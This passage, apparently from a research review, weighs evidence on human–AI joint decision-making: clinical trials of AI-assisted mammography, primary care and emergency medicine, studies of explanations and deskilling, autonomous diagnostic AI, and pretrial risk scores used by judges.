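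Making people more reluctant to change their answers can also lower their overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the person was right in 13%. Suppose that answering before they see the AI's answer makes people 10 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, but 10 points less likely to adopt a right answer from the AI when their own is wrong. They would gain 1.3 points of accuracy from the first effect and lose 2.1 from the second. The net loss grows as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person.

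Having a doctor judge first may also help her keep her diagnostic skills, as Schlicker and colleagues note, and it leaves a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her. A hospital could also use this order where the AI's rare errors are much more harmful than the doctor's, but it would first need evidence that doctors in that setting catch more of the AI's errors when they judge first.

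### Giving the doctor and the AI different work

Another approach is to stop having the doctor and the AI judge every case together. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, described one version of this in a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, an AI was better than 78% of them at ranking X-rays by likelihood of disease, yet giving radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its predictions too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues also found. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when it was uncertain.

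Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. To see how this could work, suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays:

| X-rays | Number | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 700 | 96% | 92% |
| AI not confident | 300 | 70% | 80% |

The AI alone would read 882 of them correctly, and the radiologist alone 884. If each reads the group they are better at, 912 are read correctly, and the radiologist has only 300 to read. The gain depends entirely on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. If it were equally accurate in both groups, sorting by confidence would achieve nothing, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

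Under this arrangement, no doctor would see the 700 cases the AI reads, including the 28 it gets wrong. A hospital could check a random sample afterwards, but that would be too late for most of those patients.

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have also argued more generally for separating the roles of doctors and AI. Within a single case, for example, software could collect a patient's earlier scans and relevant history, the radiologist could interpret the new scan without AI, and the software could then draft the report from her findings. She would still make the diagnosis and would never have to choose between her reading and the AI's, but the AI could not correct her if she missed something.

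Few experiments test role clarity directly. Everett et al. and Schlicker et al. varied who judged first, but the doctor always made the final decision, and neither study varied who would be held responsible for a mistake. A direct test would keep the AI, the cases and the order the same and change only what doctors are told about their job. Some could be told to catch the AI's errors, and others that they are responsible for the diagnosis and may use the AI as they like. There is good reason to think that vague roles cause problems, but little experimental evidence of how much clearer roles would improve decisions.

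### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

Explanations are meant to help doctors decide whether to trust an AI's answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

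| What radiologists saw | AI's diagnosis right | Gain over no AI, in points | Wrong AI diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis by itself | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

(For the list, the second and last columns count only the diagnosis in first place. The ranges arise because the researchers separated wrong diagnoses with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones.)

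The 12.2-point gain has an interval from 5.3 to 19.2. The gains from the other two formats could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists evaluate the AI's answer, whereas a list may stop them from thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

The comparison with lists supports this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when these came at the top of a list. But radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning were more accurate partly because they got better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step.

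Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by analysing only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists then scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the diagnosis alone and 78% without AI. The reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The check left out the cases where the format could have mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The experiment is good evidence that better prompting and visible reasoning together helped radiologists, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped them catch mistakes.

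In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse when the model gave a biased response about a rare blood disease. Showing doctors the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect.

### Image explanations of a biased model

When an AI reads images, its explanation is often a map highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such maps would expose a systematic flaw in a model. According to OR Manager's *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023), the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure. Half of them saw explanations with the AI's decisions.

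Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell substantially when the model was biased, and the explanations did not undo the harm, even though they revealed the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

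A highlighted region shows where the model found its evidence but leaves the clinician to work out why that evidence matters. For example, she may have to notice that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bone density has no bearing on the diagnosis, and conclude that the model has learned to use age as a shortcut. If the highlighted area is in the lungs, the model may have used the right part of the image and still misinterpreted it.

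Image explanations may add little even when the model works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with its prediction. Adding an image explanation raised this to 88.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

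### Fairness explanations in a parole experiment

An explanation can also describe a model's general tendencies. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. Each decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

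The researchers used real criminal records from Florida, where arrest patterns differ by race. To remove the link between race and criminal history, they assigned copies of each history equally to Black and white men and women, with names and ages drawn at random. Participants therefore could not justify treating these groups differently by differences in their records.

People made decisions with significantly less ethnic and sex bias when they had fairness explanations than when they decided alone. But they also had the AI's recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The improvement in fairness over the same kind of recommendations without explanations was marginal. Participants also performed the task better with the explanations.

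The researchers generated the bias figures in the charts at random, with equal numbers of high and low ones, so the charts did not describe a real model and could not have helped participants work out which recommendations were wrong. If the charts made people fairer, they probably did so by reminding them to think about bias. A plain written reminder, which the experiment did not test, might work equally well. Members of a parole board, who make such decisions every week, might stop noticing such a reminder.

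### Checking an answer or being persuaded by it

An explanation helps someone check an answer if it tends to look less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. A doctor finds its explanations convincing for 90% of the right diagnoses but only 30% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. An unconvincing explanation multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, which lowers the probability to about 36%, so she should look for another diagnosis.

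Now suppose the AI writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, and she finds 90% of its explanations convincing in both cases. The odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever she reads, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that the AI is right, even if it makes her more confident.

How well people can tell whether an AI is right depends partly on what they know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained itself in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

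An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the person reading it can check its claims against something else. If a radiologist reads "The scan shows a two-centimetre mass in the left kidney", she can look at the scan to see whether the mass is there. "The overall pattern is most consistent with cancer" gives her nothing to look for. Even a specific claim is of little use if she has no time to check it, or if the scan is so ambiguous that she sees whatever the explanation has led her to expect.

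When a decision depends on values, an explanation can help people check only part of an AI's recommendation. If an AI recommends withdrawing a ventilator because the patient is unlikely to wake and said ten years ago that she would not want to live with severe disabilities, her family can check whether she said so, and her doctors can question the forecast. They can't check in the same way whether her remark should outweigh a small chance of recovery, though a fluent argument may still persuade them that it should.

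## Evidence from working clinics and hospitals

Trials with real patients can measure outcomes that written cases can't, such as whether a missed cancer appears a year later or a sick child gets better. But most have no AI-alone arm, in which the AI decides patients' cases by itself, because hospitals can hardly withhold doctors from sick people. Without that arm, a trial can show that doctors do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that they also do better than AI alone (synergy).

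### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the AI as Transpara, a commercial program. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

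A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back for tests. The AI replaced the second reader in most cases. This cut the number of readings by 44%, according to an interim analysis described in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so roughly one mammogram in eight still went to a second radiologist.

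The main results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, from which the approximate number of cancers follows:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
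| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with no more false alarms and much less work. It is less certain whether it also prevented interval cancers. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues showed what they had set out to show, that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. The data don't establish ecancer's claim that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

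The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, and those women benefited from early treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish the two groups. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, which is encouraging, although this difference could also be due to chance.

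The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most mammograms. It had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologist improved on the AI's judgment.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes as they type. A green tick means that the AI found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert stays on the screen until she acknowledges it, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

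Michigan Public reported in July 2026 on an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the AI tool and said she would have missed it on any other day. The tool could prompt her to examine the child more carefully, but it couldn't listen to the heart.

Penda first gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that reviewers still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI, compared with about 57% without it.

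OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers judged written notes, so an officer who documented her work better could appear to have treated her patients better. Two reviewers reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there had been an error.

At first, officers with the tool ignored many of its alerts. They ended 35 to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how their record compared with their peers'. Their rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while their colleagues' rate stayed at about 40%. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, compared with 13% after the changes, so Penda achieved most of the benefit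 by changing how people worked with the AI.

A second trial measured whether patients recovered. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups were spread differently across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI might have done anything from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one.

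So a large benefit to patients is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Nearly all the patients recovered anyway, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions. Experts more often rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, but as in the first study, they were judging from the notes.

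Experts examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers, who received no coaching or incentives, followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The officers appear to have relied on the AI too little, like the kidney doctors who rejected good advice about written cases.

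Neither Penda study tested the AI deciding alone. The high rating of the red alerts doesn't show how well it would do so, because the rating covers only cases in which the AI flagged a problem. It leaves out the mistakes the AI missed, which would matter most if nobody else were deciding.

### Faster answers and falling use

Software can save doctors time without making them more accurate. The ALLIANCE trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for medical use in Europe since March 2025. The trial used three written cases, not patients. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed rare rheumatic diseases with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources.

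Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that doctors using AI software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for doctors using ordinary searches. Their leading diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the search group. Before consulting anything, the two groups had been right 22.2% and 23.3% of the time. The software therefore seems to have helped about as much as ordinary searching, in less than half the time.

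ALLIANCE did test the AI alone, and it was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the assisted doctors, so they would have gained little by following it more closely. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the opposite of the pattern at Penda. Doctors with the software rated their confidence at 57% on average, far above their accuracy. The study used only three cases, so all these results depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

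*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a tool that suggests diagnoses and treatments, in a large hospital's emergency department for four weeks. The study covered 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions appropriate. The researchers found no harm to patients, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

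Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of her shift would have a 17% chance six hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but later hours may also have been busier, or doctors may have had more unfinished work. Fatigue within a shift can't by itself explain why use also fell from week to week. Doctors may have lost interest in a new tool or decided that it was rarely useful. They used it more when consulting radiologists, so they may have been saving it for cases where they expected it to help.

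Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that SHAKED shortened admission by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes at Rambam hospital in Haifa. The study found only a 9-minute reduction in the time for consultations, which could be due to chance. It had no AI-alone arm, and the 99 approved suggestions can't substitute for one, because reviewers can find a suggestion appropriate even when a doctor had a better idea.

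Other tools have had clearer effects. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, found better results where hospitals built AI into staff routines than where it issued passive alerts. In a study of 6,848 American patients with pneumonia, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI support. In another study, of 20,506 patients, software prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill people about their care, and the rate of recorded conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The AI made these ethically important conversations more likely but left their content to the clinician and patient, so a score for the AI alone would have meant little.

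### Comparing doctors' decisions with the AI's advice

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 461 online urgent-care visits that came closer to comparing assisted doctors with the AI alone. An AI took the patient's history and recommended what to do, and a doctor then made the final decision. The study's reviewers later rated the AI's recommendation as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctor's decision as optimal in 67.1%. They rated the AI's recommendation better than the doctor's decision in 20.8% of visits and worse in 11.3%.

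At first sight, ordinary practice shows the same pattern as the pooled experiments. The AI noticed warning signs and followed guidelines more often than doctors did, but doctors were better at combining information and avoiding needless emergency department visits.

But nobody knows how many of the doctors had read the AI's recommendation. Those who hadn't were unaided, so the result may reflect how doctors perform alone more than how they use advice. The researchers also left out cases in which the AI had low confidence, where a doctor would probably have helped most. The reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI, and they rated the recommendations rather than patients' outcomes. Ba Srada and colleagues add that commercial involvement raised the risk of bias. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that patients would be safer without the doctor.

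### Skills after the AI is switched off

A doctor can catch an AI's mistakes only if she can still do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that doctors lose this ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was active only on some days, so the doctors still performed some examinations without it.

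The study compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational before-and-after study had no control group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

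The doctors also became busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors with less time for each patient may miss more growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

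It is also unclear how much the drop mattered for patients. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these are the most likely to become cancer. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI.

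In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that if the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to remove. They think the shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Their argument assumes that the doctors shifted their attention to something useful, which the study did not measure.

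Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis for trials to test. They also noted that the same doctors may work both with and without AI in the randomized trials that found it raises adenoma detection by about 8 points on average. If using AI makes those doctors worse when they work without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group.

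Other evidence suggests that AI can help clinicians learn rather than lose skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes a reassuring sign from colonoscopy with AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI flagged them. Results may differ between the two settings because Penda's tool flagged officers' mistakes after they had made a choice, whereas the colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it.

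### Where AI already decides alone

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the best-established use of autonomous AI in medicine. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so patients need regular checks. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that checks for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

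*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects diabetic eye disease on its own. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of specialists at a reading centre, who had better photographs and detailed scans of the retina. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. About 24% of the patients had more than mild disease, so among 1,000 similar patients, the software would miss about 30 and refer about 71 unnecessarily.

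Unlike most of the others, this trial measured the AI alone but had no group of assisted doctors, so it can't show whether a specialist who checked each result would have caught some of those 30 patients. For many patients, however, the realistic alternative to an AI test is no examination at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% in the second. A less accurate test can therefore find more disease if many more patients take it.

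ChestLink, an AI system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has more autonomy than the AI in the Swedish mammography trial. It received European certification in 2022 to issue reports by itself on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists read only the remaining X-rays.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested software on past chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% in the radiologists' original reports, but it achieved this by flagging most of the normal ones too. It would have cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, and radiologists would still have had to read the rest.

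The software correctly cleared 120 normal X-rays but also cleared 10 abnormal ones. About one in 13 of the X-rays that no radiologist would have seen was abnormal, though nearly all the abnormalities were not critical. The proportion would be lower in a population with fewer sick people. The study used old X-rays, so it measured the AI alone without exposing any patient to its decisions. It did not test radiologists assisted by the AI.

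Utah's pilots add treatment to the decisions that AI can make alone. In both Nolla Health's acne program and Doctronic's prescription renewals, physicians move in stages from approving every prescription to checking samples. This process is much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, physicians would have about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in the first 100 patients and about a 39% chance in the first 500. Once they checked only a 10% sample, they would miss about nine in ten of these mistakes.

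Nolla's pilot began only in October 2026, too recently to show much about rare side effects or missed diagnoses. The program requires 95% agreement with physicians, but agreement doesn't measure whether patients do better. That would require comparing their health with that of similar patients who got their prescriptions the usual way. For renewals, the comparison would also have to count people who would otherwise have run out of their medicine.

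In eye screening, X-ray clearing and acne prescriptions, the AI has only a few possible outputs, so developers can test each of them. Specialists can usually agree on the right answer, or at least check it later, and patients with a positive or uncertain result can go to a doctor. An AI that could recommend any treatment for any complaint would be much harder to test this way, even if it were more accurate on average.

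Sending difficult cases to a doctor protects patients only when the AI recognises that a case is difficult. After a confident mistake, someone with acne can see that a cream isn't working and ask for help. A diabetic patient wrongly given the all-clear should be tested again a year later, though some damage may have occurred by then. If the AI clears an abnormal chest X-ray, the patient may have no reason to return until symptoms appear.

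## Evidence from courts, child protection and public benefits

It is hard to tell whether judges decide better than an algorithm would, because a judge who jails someone before trial never finds out whether that person would have behaved well if released. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who misses a cancer often finds out later, when the patient falls ill.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. Many courts give judges a risk score, which a formula or computer model calculates mostly from the defendant's age and criminal record. The score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also release 70, but not all the same ones:

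| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Commit a crime if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| releases | would release | 60 | 9 |
| releases | would jail | 10 | 5 |
| jails | would release | 10 | unknown |
| jails | would jail | 20 | unknown, but irrelevant here |

The judge's releases led to 14 crimes. The algorithm's would have led to 9, plus however many the ten defendants in the third row would have committed. The algorithm is better only if those ten would have committed fewer than five crimes. A researcher could estimate how many they would have committed from released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed these ten because of something not in the records, such as a threat one of them made in the courtroom. The estimate would then be too low, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

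### Simulated gains from replacing bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reduced this problem by using differences between judges in New York City. Some judges release more defendants than others, and chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so different judges' defendants should be similar on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 in 100 and a strict one 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers know how they behaved.

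The algorithm did much better than the judges. In one simulation, it cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without raising crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.)

The comparison between lenient and strict judges is persuasive, but it doesn't quite test an algorithm deciding alone, because the lenient judge had already jailed the ten people who worried her most. Simulating an algorithm that decides every case still requires estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved. The study also can't show how judges would have done with the algorithm's help, because none of them saw its predictions.

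The economist Ashesh Rambachan made a more cautious estimate for the same city. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This supports replacing or correcting some judges' predictions, but it does not show that an algorithm would predict better than all of them.

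### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did see a score, along with a recommendation they could overrule. The records came from a large mid-Atlantic city and date from between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

The researchers compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Fixing the share matters because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, even if she is good at telling who is dangerous. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, the researchers compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges. For example, if misconduct among low-scoring defendants is 10% for judges who release 80% of them and 11%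 for judges who release 90%, it might be about 12% for a judge who released them all. That last step is an extrapolation, but several other methods gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random.

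The better judges had similar politics and years of experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which were in the algorithm's data. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

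The study shows half of the pattern from the pooled experiments: most assisted judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. It doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without the score. The 10% also complicate the case for automation, because requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would lose what the best judges add. To let only those judges overrule it, a court would first need enough data to identify them.

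### The randomized trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment is a score based on a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the score by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge would see it. The judge could release a defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

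| Decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both favour signature release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge releases, score recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge requires cash bail, score recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and score both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it more often, in 75.5% of cases instead of 69.9%. But it did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and the share of defendants who had to pay cash bail stayed at about 25%.

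Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure the change in accuracy without knowing how everyone would have behaved. Let Y = 1 if a defendant would misbehave after signature release, and D = 1 if the judge requires cash bail. The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misbehaves or by requiring cash from someone who wouldn't have, so the error rate is

Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) + Pr(Y = 0, D = 1).

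The second term is unknown, but it equals Pr(Y = 0) − Pr(Y = 0, D = 0). The error rate is therefore

Pr(Y = 0) + Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) − Pr(Y = 0, D = 0).

Researchers can observe the last two terms because both concern people the judge released. They can't observe Pr(Y = 0), but it is the same in both groups because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random, so it cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other.

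The same method doesn't work for the score alone, because a judge set bail in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results the score might have had. Those limits still showed that the score alone would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. It was also less accurate overall than the judge, with or without the score, at predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

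A rough calculation for violent crime shows how they could reach that conclusion. The judge released 357 people for whom the score recommended cash bail. About 5% of all defendants, or 95 people, went on to commit a new violent crime. Even if all 95 were among the 357, the score would have been wrong about the other 262, while the judge was wrong about 95, a difference of 167 mistakes. The judge also required cash bail from 159 people for whom the score recommended release. Even if none of them would have become violent, that would offset only 159 of the 167 mistakes. So even on the assumptions most favourable to it, the score would have made about as many mistakes as the judge.

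### Why the Dane County result is different

In the pooled experiments, people who were better than the AI made better decisions with its help, on average. The Dane County judge was also better than the score, but seeing it did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

The score did worse than the judge partly because it was harsher, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases compared with the judge's 25%. Angelova and colleagues made their algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they compared only how well judge and algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County trial tested the recommendations as the county had set them, so its result also depended on how cautious they were. A score could rank defendants better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if the county set the cut-off for cash bail too low.

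The judge also had information that the score didn't use, and the result may reflect one unusually good judge. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, note that an earlier analysis of the same trial evaluated only one judge. If Dane County's judge resembled the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, the two studies' results would be consistent.

Whether the judge or the score did better also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio tested. Someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as needless bail therefore can't use this trial to choose between the judge and the score.

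The trial is limited evidence about modern AI because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Llama 3 is now an old model, though a newer one would still lack whatever the judge learned from the hearing.

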